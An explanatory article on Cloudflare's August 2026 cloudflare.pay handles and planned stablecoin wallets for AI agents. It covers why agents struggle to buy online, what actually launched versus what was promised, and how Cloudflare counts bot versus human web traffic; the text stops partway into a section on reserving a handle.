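# Cloudflare's permanent ID and wallet for AI shopping agents

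## Why AI agents have trouble buying things online

On 4 August 2026 Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, announced cloudflare.pay, a permanent web name that an AI agent can show to a seller, and Cloudflare Wallets, which will let AI agents spend digital dollars within limits that their owners set. Only name reservation was available that day, and the company promised the wallets in the coming months. Both products are meant to help AI agents complete purchases. Software can now search, compare and choose on a person's behalf, but it often cannot buy, because sign-up pages and payment forms are designed for people to fill in.

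### Agents, bots, APIs and keys

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task for someone in several steps, such as finding and buying something. An agent asked to find a cheap source of rainfall records opens providers' websites, compares their prices, tries a sample and, where it can, buys access. Many agents do not run on their owner's computer. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a position paper by Bryan Becker of Cloudflare, who defines personal AI agents as automations that take a person's instructions and pursue a goal by controlling a browser or a computer in the cloud. His examples are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. These agents contact a shop from their operator's computer, so the shopkeeper learns little about the customer.

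"Bot" is a broader term than "agent" and covers any program that requests web pages automatically, including search engine crawlers and scanners that look for security holes. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, sort bots by what they do on a site: some build a search index, some collect text to train AI models, and some act immediately for a particular person, who is often waiting for the result. Only the last group brings the site a possible customer.

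An API is a service that programs call directly, without a page made for people. For example, a weather company's website shows a map, while its API returns the temperatures as plain data. Providers of paid APIs usually give each customer an API key, a long secret string that the customer's program sends with every request so that the provider knows which account to charge.

Agentic commerce means buying and selling in which an AI agent acts for the buyer, the seller or both. In *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* (Roberts, 2026), Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, Stephanie Cohen, says a very basic version has existed for years in services such as Amazon's Subscribe and Save, which repeats a customer's order for the same product. A repeat order involves no choice between sellers, but an AI agent can choose a seller, so it visits businesses that have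 never dealt with its owner.

Cloudflare's payment tools use USDC, a stablecoin issued by the company Circle (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*). A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency, in this case the US dollar. Stablecoins suit agents mostly for practical reasons, because a program can hold them and send a few cents' worth to another program without a card number or a form.

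Identity schemes for agents rest on pairs of cryptographic keys, which are a different thing from API keys. The holder of a pair keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody altered the message on the way. The private key itself never travels, so the person who checks a signature gains nothing with which to forge one. (An API key, by contrast, works for whoever gets hold of it.)

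Web Bot Auth already lets bots sign their web requests with a cryptographic key. But a valid signature proves only that the holder of a certain key sent the request, not who the holder is, and the public key is a string of characters that no person could recognise. Cloudflare's new names give the key a readable label, much as domain names stand in for numerical addresses.

### Cloudflare's place between visitors and websites

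Cloudflare can offer such a scheme because its network sits between its customers' websites and their visitors. A website owner who signs up points the site's domain name at Cloudflare's network, so a request for a page arrives first at one of Cloudflare's data centres, where software inspects it. The software can answer from a stored copy of the page, pass the request on to the owner's server, give the visitor a test, or block the request before it reaches the owner's server.

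More than 20% of the web and 36% of the world's most-visited websites sit behind Cloudflare's network, and nearly 80% of leading AI companies use Cloudflare, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. These are the company's own numbers. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* also cites Cloudflare for its figure of roughly one website in five.

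Site owners have long had a milder tool, a file called robots.txt that lists which bots may read which pages. A bot's operator can ignore that file but not a network block, though the operator can try to get past the block by disguising the bot.

Shopping agents can be blocked while researching a product, well before checkout. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents and training crawlers from pages with ads on new domains, while letting search crawlers through. Lee and Becker reason that an ad is a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page. The default covers new customers and new websites from existing customers, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026) confirmed two days after the start date that the blocking had begun. The default can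 keep an agent from reading ad-supported product reviews before it buys a vacuum cleaner, for example. Owners can change the setting, and newer controls listed in Cloudflare's *Changelog* let them set separate rules for each of the most common personal agents.

Rules of this kind work only on agents that the filter recognises. In Cloudflare's tool for watching logins and sign-ups, requests from an unrecognised AI assistant look like ordinary traffic. Anyone can design an ID that lets websites recognise AI agents, but it is useful only if many websites check it. Cloudflare can do this for a large share of websites without each owner rewriting the site.

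Cloudflare also handles payment for sellers. Its Monetization Gateway charges agents for each request. Cloudflare presents the price and grants access once the payment clears, so the seller does not have to build a checkout for programs. Grigera Naón reported at the end of September that the tool was in a closed beta for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States. InfoQ sees Cloudflare's reach as its main argument, since Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Circle and the card networks had all entered the field earlier.

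### A sign-up that fails

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find the best API for turning street addresses into map coordinates. The agent researches ten providers and picks three to test, which would cost a few cents each. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* starts with what often happens next.

A login page is designed for people, so an agent has to work out from the page's code which field takes which information and which button submits the form. Galilee, Papper and Galloni, in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, describe the same problem with a to-do list. To add one item, an agent must read the code, guess which button means "Add" and simulate a click, which may fail if the page has changed since the agent last read it.

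Current agents can often manage that much, but the tests around the form are harder because they are meant to keep programs out. Gradient's *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents* lists several, including CAPTCHAs (puzzles that are supposed to be easy only for people), limits based on how fast humans click, and checks that assume one device per person. Some sites also flag "impossible travel", when one user seems to log in from two distant places within a short time. An agent that runs in data centres on several continents can trigger this flag without doing anything wrong. Gradient invests in companies that build browser agents, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the measures it lists are ordinary.

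If the agent gets through, the provider asks for a payment method, which the agent doesn't have. The developer could give it a card number, but that would let the agent spend up to the card's limit at almost any shop, which is a lot of trust for a test worth a few cents. So the agent stops and asks the developer to enter the card. Someone still has to generate an API key and pass it to the agent, and the agent has to learn how to call the service. Papper writes that agents often give up and hand registration, payment and key generation back to a person. The developer who delegated the job then has to sign up with all three providers.

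Papper gives no figure for how often this happens, and Cloudflare is selling the remedy. The problem is smaller for a developer who already knows which API to use, since the agent can keep using the key from one manual sign-up. It becomes serious when the agent chooses the service, because the owner cannot register in advance with services the agent has not found yet.

Cloudflare had already removed this obstacle for its own services. Coding agents can open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, register a domain and get the token they need to deploy software, with minimal approval from a person, according to Neowin's *AI agents can now provision Cloudflare on behalf of their users*. These agents still face a login page at other providers.

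Papper says AI agents have trouble buying things online because they lack a stable identifier to sign up with and a native way to pay.

A stable identifier lets a seller recognise a returning customer. Without one, some ordinary sales practices stop working. Papper points out that a company can easily give a person a free week, but one person can start dozens of agents, and each could ask for the free week as a new customer. Cloudflare's announcement describes businesses as stuck between locking everything down and accepting the risk. Both options cost money. Galilee and colleagues argue that an agent makes requests for a paying person, so a site that blocks the agent blocks its own customer. A site that lets the agent in may lose money later, according to Becker's account in Rijo, because it absorbs the cost of a disputed purchase without having dealt directly with the buyer.

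A native payment method lets a program pay without a form or a person's help. Cloudflare chose x402, an open protocol that attaches a payment to the web request.

For the cheapest purchases, a means of payment might be nearly enough without an identifier. An agent that pays for each request may need no account, and therefore no API key, because the seller already has the money and owes nothing further. Papper counts trying an API without an account among the benefits of the design, and Cloudflare plans to let users decide whether their agents identify themselves. An identifier becomes useful when the seller takes a risk on the buyer, as with a free trial or sign-up credits.

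### Paying for access and buying goods

Roberts said the service will equip an AI agent to go shopping. Shopping covers two kinds of purchase that have little in common.

One kind of purchase is payment for digital access, such as a database query, a news article, or a single run of someone else's AI model. The seller delivers in the same exchange, usually within seconds, and there is nothing to ship or return. The sums can be tiny. Galilee and colleagues imagine a recipe site that never made a profit from ads and instead charges agents a fraction of a cent per page. According to Roberts, Cohen reasons that publishers sell subscriptions because people are more willing to pay once for a bundle than many times for its parts. Bots can easily make hundreds of small payments, so a publisher could sell them the same information piece by piece, often for pennies.

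The early numbers for x402 are on that scale. The Defiant cites a tracker called Agent Economy, which counted 160.6 million transactions worth $41.2 million, or about 26 cents each. According to the tracker, these totals include tests, infrastructure traffic and repeated calls to the same service, so they are a poor measure of real demand, and the average is at best a rough guide to the size of a typical payment.

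Buying a pair of shoes is more complicated, and the price may be several hundred times higher. The shop needs a name and a delivery address, the parcel arrives days later, and the buyer may return it or dispute the charge. Card companies have long had procedures for all this and are now adapting them to agents. Grigera Naón notes that in April 2025 Visa presented tools that let agents pay without giving merchants the actual card number, and Mastercard announced a programme for verified agents that buy within limits set by the user. Cloudflare (2025) announced that it was working with Visa and other large payments companies to build a way to authenticate shopping agents.

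Cloudflare's documentation describes Cloudflare Wallets as a way for accounts and their agents to pay for access to APIs and content. A shoe shop could accept stablecoins too, but it would still have to handle delivery, returns and disputes, which a wallet with a spending cap doesn't do. Cohen expects developers and AI companies looking for data to use it first, and ordinary consumers to follow once someone has built shopping agents that are easy to use. Cloudflare is aiming at customers like a developer whose agent buys map data by the request. For now, the card networks' tools offer more of what a household needs to have an agent order its groceries.

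## What Cloudflare launched in August 2026 and what worked

Cloudflare announced its two products on 4 August in a press release and a longer blog post. Will Papper wrote the blog post. He works on agent payments at Cloudflare and co-founded Syndicate, a platform for blockchain developers, according to The Defiant's *Cloudflare Launches Stablecoin Wallets for AI Agents, Opens cloudflare.pay Handles*.

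The first product, cloudflare.pay, gives a Cloudflare account a handle in the form of a web address, such as example.cloudflare.pay. The second, Cloudflare Wallets, will have two types of wallet. A person or organisation will fund and control an Account Wallet, which holds stablecoins. The owner can then create Virtual Wallets for agents. Each agent will operate its Virtual Wallet with an API key and spend up to a cap that the owner sets.

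Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's co-founder and chief executive, presented the products mainly as a way to create trust. He said in Cloudflare's press release that online buying is shifting from people to agents, and that a business needs to know who sent the agent visiting it. Stephanie Cohen, the chief strategy officer, talked more about revenue. She told Roberts that the internet needs a different business model and payments that can support it, and that Cloudflare is building towards a future where "every interaction on the internet is a chance for commerce". The handle serves Prince's purpose by linking an agent to an owner, while Cohen's depends on the wallet, since websites can only charge agents that have money.

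The intended users were Cloudflare's own customers. Papper writes that Account Wallets are for people who own and use Cloudflare accounts, and Cloudflare's press release introduced both products as tools for agents "deployed on Cloudflare", meaning agents that run on the company's computers. Roberts wrote more broadly of an identity for "any user". Cloudflare has not said whether an agent that runs elsewhere could use a Virtual Wallet. It may be able to, since an API key normally works from any computer, but its owner will need a Cloudflare account either way.

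### The status of each feature

On 4 August customers could reserve a handle at cloudflare.pay. According to Cloudflare's documentation, last updated on 19 August, Cloudflare ties a reserved handle to the customer's account, publishes a page at that address showing only the handle, and adds the account to a list to be notified when wallets open. The page has no key that a merchant could use to check an agent's signature. The customer can't send, receive or hold money with the handle, and Cloudflare warns that a reservation does not guarantee a wallet later.

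The table compares what Cloudflare promised with what worked. "MCP tools" are functions that an AI model can call through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services.

| Feature | What Cloudflare promised on 4 August | Worked that day? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle reservation | A unique name for each Cloudflare account | Yes | Available |
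| Funding | Owners add money in supported countries, or send stablecoins they already hold | No | No opening announced |
| Agent spending | Agents pay for APIs, content and MCP tools over x402 | No | No opening announced |
| Virtual Wallets | Owners create wallets for individual agents and set limits on them | No | No opening announced |
| Withdrawal | Owners take money out when they need it | No | No opening announced |
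| Agent names | Owners extend the handle to an agent, as in research.example.cloudflare.pay | No | No opening announced |

The evidence for the December column is a few months old. It includes the page of 19 August and a preview copy of the same documentation, dated 27 August, in which Cloudflare still wrote that the wallets "will let" agents pay. InfoQ also found in late August that customers could only claim handles. The newest item in Cloudflare's list of payments posts is dated 30 September and is about the Monetization Gateway, the tool for sellers.

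Cloudflare's wallet has very probably not opened for general use. Documentation can lag behind a product, but Cloudflare would have every reason to announce a working wallet. A small private test is possible. Grigera Naón reported on 30 September that the gateway's closed beta included buyers as well as sellers. Those buyers must be paying from some wallet, but she didn't say whose. It could be any wallet that supports x402, so their presence is only weak evidence that Cloudflare is testing its own.

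Cloudflare promised full wallet access "in the coming months". Rohin Lohe, a Cloudflare product manager, later told Grigera Naón that the gateway should be widely available by early 2027. Opening the wallets on a similar schedule would make sense because the gateway needs buyers, but Lohe did not commit Cloudflare to that.

### Headlines and Cloudflare's own wording

Several headlines suggested a finished product. Roberts's headline in Fortune said Cloudflare had "just launched" a wallet "for AI shopping". The Defiant also used "launches" and opened its article by describing a balance that agents now had, although its subheading said that funding and spending would come later. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* overstated the launch more, because Cloudflare had not issued any wallets. The Block's *Cloudflare kicks off stablecoin wallet rollout for AI agents* (2026)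 was more accurate. It described the "early stages" of a rollout and said at the top that funding and payment would come later.

Papper was careful about tense in most of his post, using "starting today" only for claiming a handle and "soon" for setting up a wallet and paying with it. Cloudflare's own press release also overstated the launch. Its headline, "Cloudflare Gives AI Agents an Identity and a Wallet", was in the present tense, and the sentence about what opened that day came near the end. In the release's legal notice, which is standard for a listed company, Cloudflare warns investors that statements containing words such as "will" describe plans it may not achieve, and nearly all the release's statements about wallets are of that kind.

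The confusion continued eight weeks later, when Grigera Naón wrote that cloudflare.pay rolled out in August and "lets" agents spend from a linked wallet. A reader could conclude that the wallets opened in August, when Cloudflare had only opened reservations for handles.

The word "shopping" is also misleading. Neither Papper's post nor the press release uses it. Papper writes about APIs, content, MCP tools and AI inference (running a trained AI model to get an answer), and Cloudflare says in the release that agents will spend on "online resources". Roberts's description of an agent equipped to go shopping brings to mind clothes and groceries. Some of that impression may come from Cohen, who envisions commerce in every interaction, which is much broader than the product her colleague described.

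Two smaller differences matter to anyone deciding whether to sign up. Roberts calls the web address permanent, but Cloudflare calls it "stable" and keeps the right to take back a reserved handle. According to the press release, merchants will be able to see who is behind an agent, but Papper makes this optional for the agent's owner, so merchants will see a name only if the owner chooses to show it.

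The address for reserving a handle is cloudflare.pay. Roberts's article, which Fortune published at 9 a.m. New York time, first called the identity tool cloudflare.id. Fortune corrected the name to cloudflare.pay at 11:45, but copies and summaries of the early version may still contain the wrong name.

### Developers first, consumers later

Cohen predicted two waves of buyers, first developers and AI companies and then ordinary consumers, but gave no dates or amounts, so the forecast is hard to test. Roberts adds that regulators will have to write rules and that merchants and payment processors will have to learn to deal with fraud.

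The first half of the forecast fits the product, because a developer who already has a Cloudflare account and an agent that needs data has little left to set up. Channel Insider's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets to Pay for APIs and Online Content* predicts the same early users and advises technology resellers to treat the wallets as an emerging platform rather than a complete payment system. The first sellers also serve these users. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) lists Cloudflare's own AI Gateway, Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits, which charge agents for access to AI models, APIs and MCP tools.

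Other companies have already announced payment tools for consumers. A week before Cloudflare's announcement, according to Roberts, the crypto payments firm MoonPay presented PayBox, a wallet for nontechnical users of Claude or OpenAI's products. Grigera Naón reports that MoonPay connected its wallet tool to the chatbot Grok in August, and that Robinhood, a brokerage, said in May that customers could let agents buy with its Gold credit card. Consumers may therefore get their first shopping agent from a chatbot or a card issuer while Cloudflare is still serving developers. These product announcements contain no evidence of how many people have bought anything this way.

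### What Cloudflare left unnamed

The Defiant noted that the announcement didn't say which stablecoins and blockchain networks the wallets would support, who would hold the money, what Cloudflare would charge, or which partners would convert ordinary money into stablecoins and back. Cloudflare also named no launch customer and referred to "supported geographies" without listing any countries. Most of the details that have emerged since concern the Monetization Gateway, and we can only infer that they apply to the wallets.

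A wallet meant for buying through the gateway will almost certainly have to support USDC on Base, a blockchain network run by the crypto exchange Coinbase, because agents pay that way in the gateway's beta. It could also support other stablecoins or networks. Cloudflare's *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, from July, mentioned a second stablecoin, Open USD, as an example. According to The Defiant's list, Cloudflare's general instructions for x402 cover ten networks, with USDC as the currency. The network matters to users because they cannot use a token on one network to directly pay a seller who accepts payment only on another.

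SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare unveils NET Dollar stablecoin to secure transactions for the agentic web* (2025) reported in September that Cloudflare also planned to introduce its own dollar-backed token, NET Dollar, for purchases by agents. Neither the press release nor Papper's post mentions NET Dollar. Cloudflare writes in the documentation that the wallets will handle stablecoins "at first", which leaves room for other kinds of money later.

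Cloudflare has not said who will hold the private keys that control a wallet's funds. If Cloudflare or a partner holds the keys, the wallet's owner depends on that company's security and solvency. An owner who holds the keys avoids that dependence but could lose the money by losing them. A business that wants to keep more than a small test balance in a wallet should find out who will hold the keys before it deposits anything.

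The charges are also unknown, except that reserving a handle is free. Cloudflare argued in July that stablecoin transfers cost next to nothing, but it could still charge a fee for the wallet. Even a small fee would matter, since a one-cent charge would raise the cost of a three-cent API call by a third.

According to Roberts, users will pay in by bank transfer, and the money will be converted into stablecoins. This detail does not appear in Cloudflare's own texts. Roberts has the transfer going into a "virtual wallet", while in Cloudflare's design the owner funds the Account Wallet and delegates spending from there. Cloudflare has not named the company that will convert the money or published a list of countries for the wallets. Only eligible buyers and sellers in the United States can join the gateway's beta, so American customers will probably get wallets first. Anyone with a Cloudflare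 account can reserve a handle, so some people may hold handles in countries where wallets are not available.

### The other releases of Agents Week

The wallet announcement was one of 27 posts in Agents Week, a series of releases that Cloudflare ran from 3 to 7 August. Jones, Samborski and Liao, in *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, list it under Tuesday, among tools that help developers take an agent from prototype to regular use. The posts about websites and publishers came on Thursday. These releases have the closest connection to agents that buy, or to sellers that serve them:

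- 3 August: the Billable Usage API lets customers track their Cloudflare usage and costs from a program.
- 4 August: Cloudflare Agents lets developers build agents, watch each run live and require a person's approval for certain steps.
- 5 August: the Agent Access Model is a framework for giving agents secure access to services on a user's behalf.
- 5 August: identity-aware analytics links AI activity to particular users and systems, which makes a sudden rise in spending easier to trace.
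- 5 August: WriteGuard gives companies finer control over risky actions that agents take through MCP.
- 6 August: Galilee and colleagues set out Cloudflare's plan for a web that agents can read, search, use and pay for.
- 6 August: a preview of WebMCP showed how a website can offer agents functions to call directly.
- 6 August: a guide to "answer engine optimization" advised site owners on getting AI agents to find and recommend their pages.
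- 6 August: Kitesurf is a browser built only for agents.
- 7 August: a post on good and bad behaviour argued for judging visitors continuously instead of once, on arrival.
- 7 August: Cloudflare combined two services for calling AI models, Workers AI and AI Gateway, under what Jones and colleagues call "one wallet". They do not connect this with Cloudflare Wallets, and a customer should not take it as a sign that those have opened.

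## Do bots now outnumber people on the web?

Bots request more web pages than people do on the sites behind Cloudflare's network, but people still make nearly two-thirds of all requests there. Both figures come from Cloudflare Radar, a public statistics service. When Cloudflare announced its wallet in August, Cohen told Roberts that bots make up around 57% of web traffic and that this has opened up new business. Most of these bots are crawlers and scanners that will never buy anything, and the AI agents that Cloudflare can recognise probably make no more than a few per cent of page requests.

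### Pages and requests

To open a web page, a browser first requests an HTML document, which holds the page's text and structure. It then separately requests each image, script and font file that the document mentions. Cohen's 57% matches bots' share of HTML requests alone on Radar, which PPC Land (2026) gave as 57.4% for the week to 5 June. Search Engine Journal (2026) found 60.6% on Radar for the week to 10 August. The two figures differ because the share moves a lot. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) put it at around 56% in early June, after it had reached 62% within the previous week.

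Bots' share is much lower when all requests are counted. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Radar's data, puts bots at 35.49% of all requests from July to September 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier.

The gap probably exists because many bots fetch only a page's text. Galilee and colleagues note that an agent doesn't apply the page's styling or look at its main picture. A person's browser fetches all of that, so each page a person opens adds several requests to the human total.

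Suppose 100 people open 10 pages each, making 1,000 page requests. Five of them also send out agents that open 300 pages each, adding 1,500. Bots then make 60% of the page requests, even though every request serves a person and nobody has left the web. Now suppose each page also has two images, which the people's browsers fetch and the agents ignore. The people make 3,000 requests and the agents still make 1,500, so the bots' share of all requests is 33%. Real traffic is messier, since bots also call APIs and most pages have more than two images, but the same behaviour can produce both of Radar's figures.

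The HTML figure is the useful one for a publisher that wants to charge by the page, but it is a poor basis for claims about "web traffic" in general. Neither figure measures how many people use the web or how long they spend there.

Radar also covers only traffic that passes through Cloudflare's network, and its worldwide average hides large differences between places. Hello Partner (2026) reported that bots made 92.8% of the page requests from Gibraltar in early June. PPC Land describes an analysis by Decodo, a company that sells tools for collecting web data, in which bots account for 73.7% of traffic from Singapore, 21.1% from the United Kingdom and 14.9% from India. These figures mostly reflect where the data centres are, since a bot on a rented server in Virginia counts as American wherever its owner lives. A British shop with mostly British customers may therefore see far fewer bots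 than the worldwide figure suggests. Its own server logs are a better guide to its bot traffic.

### How Cloudflare recognises a bot

Cloudflare gives each request a score from 1 (almost certainly a program) to 99 (almost certainly a person). According to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*, Radar counts requests scoring below 30 as bot traffic and the rest as human.

According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, software compares the request with a database of known bot fingerprints, and a clear match produces a score of 1. A machine learning model sets most of the other scores. It uses the request's headers, the course of the session and browser signals to estimate the probability that a person made the request. Cloudflare can also insert a small script into the page to detect browsers that run without a visible window, as many automated browsers do.

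The method makes mistakes in both directions. Botcrawl's *Cloudflare Says Bots Are 57% of Web Traffic but They Are Wrong* argues that the true share is higher, because a bot that imitates an ordinary browser can be counted as human. Botcrawl sells traffic monitoring, but the point is sound. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic. Nobody knows how far the two kinds of error cancel out on Cloudflare's network.

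Some visits can't be correctly labeled as either human or bot. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore report sessions that pass from a person to an agent and back, for example when a customer browses a shop and leaves the checkout to an assistant.

The model also retrains as it runs, so the bots' share can rise when only the detector has changed. This may have happened on 24 September 2026. Bots had averaged 35.16% of all requests since the start of the month. Their share jumped by about two points that day and averaged 39.63% for the rest of the month. It also jumped on the same date in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects a change in classification, because bots in unrelated countries are unlikely to all get busier on the same day. Lee and Elmore had written in August that Cloudflare would soon introduce a new, continuously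 learning model, which could explain the jump, but Cloudflare has not confirmed this. Until it does, the average for the whole quarter is safer to quote than the figure for late September.

### The date of the crossover

Cloudflare dates the crossover to June 2026. Prince announced on 3 June that bots had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history", which he had expected in 2027. But TechSpot reports that he placed the crossover somewhere in "the last few months", and SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reports that he called the data "a bit messy".

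Cloudflare's earlier figures contradict the "first time" claim. *Cloudflare Radar Special Report* (Weiss, 2026) had already put bots at more than half of HTML page requests in March, when Prince was still forecasting a crossover in 2027. On average in 2025, people made 43.5% of HTML requests, AI bots 4.2% and other bots 47.9%, according to PPC Land. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) lists Google's crawler separately at 4.5%, because it collects pages both for search and for AI training. Together, bots made 56.6% of requests, almost exactly their share in June 2026. The annual review and the live chart may sort requests slightly differently, so a difference of a point or two between them means little, but bots were clearly ahead in both.

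Other companies date the change earlier. According to Osmonbekov, the French technology group Thales dates it to 2023 and attributes 53% of traffic to bots in its 2026 report. TechnologyChecker explains that Thales measures traffic to the applications it protects, where logins and checkouts attract more bots than usual. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Majority of Web Traffic Comes From Robots* reported more than a decade ago that the security company Incapsula had studied 1.45 billion visits to 20,000 sites and attributed only 40% of the traffic to people.

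| Bots' share | Share of what | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Visits to 20,000 sites in Incapsula's network | 90 days, more than a decade ago | Smithsonian Magazine |
| 56.6% | HTML requests, Cloudflare | 2025 | PPC Land and Belson |
| 53% | Traffic to applications that Thales protects | 2026 report | Osmonbekov |
| 57.4% | HTML requests, Cloudflare | Week to 5 June 2026 | PPC Land |
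| 60.6% | HTML requests, Cloudflare | Week to 10 August 2026 | Search Engine Journal |
| 35.49% | All requests, Cloudflare | July to September 2026 | TechnologyChecker |

The rows do not form a trend, because they measure different things on different sites. Across Cloudflare's whole network, bots still make fewer requests than people. Their share of requests grew by about 5.4 percentage points in the past year, and at that pace it would reach half in a little under three years.

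Anyone can check the current number on Radar. The chart in Cloudflare's *Bot vs. Human* can cover HTML alone or all content, so it helps to check that setting and the dates before quoting a percentage.

### How many of the bots are AI agents

Prince credited the crossover to agents. Radar's chart counts bots of every kind, so Search Engine Journal rightly treats the 57.4% figure as an upper limit on agent traffic. Some news outlets went further than Prince and treated all bots as agents. SiliconANGLE attributed the entire 57.4% to "agentic bots", and FutureCIO wrote in *Cloudflare unveils new tools and integrations to help companies adapt* (2026) that AI agents generate more than half of all web requests.

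Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) sorts AI bots by much the same three purposes as Lee and Becker: "training", "search" (here, finding material for a chatbot's answers) and "user action" (tasks that a user has set). User action comes closest to the AI agents that might one day carry a wallet. By TechnologyChecker's count, it made up 3.66% of AI crawling from July to September 2026, compared with 47.62% for training, 8.26% for search and 38.86% for crawlers with mixed purposes.

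(PPC Land reported in June that training crawlers made 50.6% of all traffic. This is almost certainly their share of AI crawling, which TechnologyChecker put at 52.3% that month.)

AI bots other than Google's crawler made 4.2% of page requests in 2025. Even if that share had since grown fivefold, to 21%, user action, at 3.66% of it, would account for less than 1% of page requests. In September, the agent that fetches pages for users of Anthropic's Claude made 5.72% of requests from verified bots (those whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed). If it had the same share among all bots that request pages, it alone would account for about 3.5% of page requests. These rough estimates may differ because Cloudflare has not sorted every agent by purpose. Both leave out agents that drive an ordinary browser and pass for people, so the true share could be higher.

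flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* makes the harshest case against Prince. It accuses him of passing off a figure for HTML as one for the whole internet, and of crediting helpful agents with traffic that mostly comes from training crawlers, which Cloudflare would like to charge. Both points about the data are largely right. Calling it a lie goes too far, since Prince linked to the chart he was quoting, where anyone could see what it measured. But the wording did suit a company that sells tools for managing and billing bots.

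But agent traffic is growing very fast. Belson found that user action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. According to Osmonbekov, HUMAN Security measured 7,851% growth in a year in its own customers' traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms. That is nearly an eightyfold increase, from a base that must have been tiny.

Prince said in June that bots could outnumber people by 1,000 to 1 within five years, according to Axios' *As click behavior rapidly switches, open internet pays the price* (2026). Across all requests on Cloudflare's network, there were 0.43 bot requests for each human one in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.55 a year later, an increase of 28%. To reach 1,000 in five years, the ratio would have to multiply by about 4.5 every year. Traffic from agents alone has recently grown faster than that, so the forecast is not absurd, but overall bot traffic has not yet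 grown that fast.

For a business deciding whether to accept payments from agents, the number of agents that reach a checkout matters more than bots' share of traffic. In 2025, 77% of agent activity went to product and search pages and only 2.3% to checkouts, according to HUMAN Security figures reported by PPC Land. The checkout share was 2.4% in May 2026. People may use agents for research but prefer to buy for themselves. Or agents may rarely reach a checkout because they have no way to pay there, which is roughly what Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov. The figures fit both explanations, and it will be possible to tell which is right only once agents have working wallets.

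### A second web for agents

Cohen told Roberts that the web was built around HTML pages because they suit people and developers, and that an internet visited mainly by bots could work differently. Bots don't need much of what is on a page, so a site could send them the same information in a shorter form. There would then be two webs, one of pages for people and one of compact text and data for agents.

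The engineering reason, according to Galilee and colleagues, is that menus and layout code cost money and take up space in the limited amount of text an AI model can consider at once. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and whoever runs it pays for each one. Jones and colleagues describe a single internet that supports both people and agents, however, and Cloudflare does not present this as a plan to separate them. In practice, the second web would often be another version of the same page.

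Parts of it already exist. With Cloudflare's Markdown for Agents, a site can answer an agent in Markdown, a plain text format with simple marks for headings and links. Cloudflare's *AI Insights* tracks how much smaller these responses are than the HTML versions. An IBM researcher notes in *The web's top user?* that many documentation sites also offer a text file for AI models, usually called llms.txt. Sites can also offer actions that agents can use. In an example from Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026), a travel site uses WebMCP to offer a flight search, and the agent supplies only an origin, a destination and a date.

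Programs used APIs to exchange data long before AI agents existed, and agents have adopted them quickly. The payments company Stripe has reported that agents issue 70% of the commands that fetch data through its API, according to Osmonbekov. Shops have been much slower to adopt tools for agents. An Originality.ai study published in May scanned more than three million websites and found only 26 public sites using the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for selling through agents, according to PPC Land.

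One argument against a split is cost. Software can turn an article into Markdown at almost no cost, but a flight search for agents is a second product that someone has to build, test and update whenever the first one changes. The savings may also be smaller than they look because, according to Cloudflare, more than half of the visits by well-behaved crawlers are to pages that have not changed since the last visit. Shorter pages reduce the data sent on each of these visits, but a reliable list of what has changed would make most of them unnecessary.

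A more serious worry is that the two versions could differ without anyone noticing. A person who sends an agent to compare prices sees only the agent's answer, so a seller could show agents a higher price or leave out a condition that the human page states clearly. Lee and Elmore describe an option that Cloudflare itself plans to release around the end of 2026, which serves fake prices or stock levels to spoil the data that unwanted bots collect. They intend it for malicious bots and propose a queue for legitimate shopping agents. But detection is imperfect, and a legitimate agent mistaken for a scraper could bring its owner a fake price. Anyone who lets an agent make a large purchase would do well to check the ordinary page first.

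Publishers also stand to lose advertising income. "Bots don't click on ads," Prince told NBC News, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Rynne Whitnah of IBM points out that advertising pays for much of the news, and that nobody has worked out how agents should pay the sites they read. A compact version for agents would probably carry no ads, but keeping agents on the HTML page would not bring the money back, because they ignore the ads there too. A good machine-readable version could still deepen the loss by making an agent's answer more useful, so that the reader has less reason to visit the site. Galilee and colleagues hope that per-page charges will replace the lost advertising income. For a publisher that still depends on advertising, it makes sense to have those charges working before making its articles easier for agents to read.

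## Claiming a permanent name for an agent's owner

An owner who wants an agent to buy things under a recognisable name first reserves a handle at cloudflare.pay. The handle belongs to the owner's Cloudflare account, and the agent uses it. Reserving one is free and takes a few minutes, but the owner cannot undo the choice.

### Reserving a handle

The owner opens cloudflare.pay and types a name to see whether anyone has claimed it. They then sign in to Cloudflare and approve a request to connect the new site to their account. In *Web Security is Too Hard*, ericlaw (2026), a blogger who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, went through these steps on launch day and became suspicious at the approval request.

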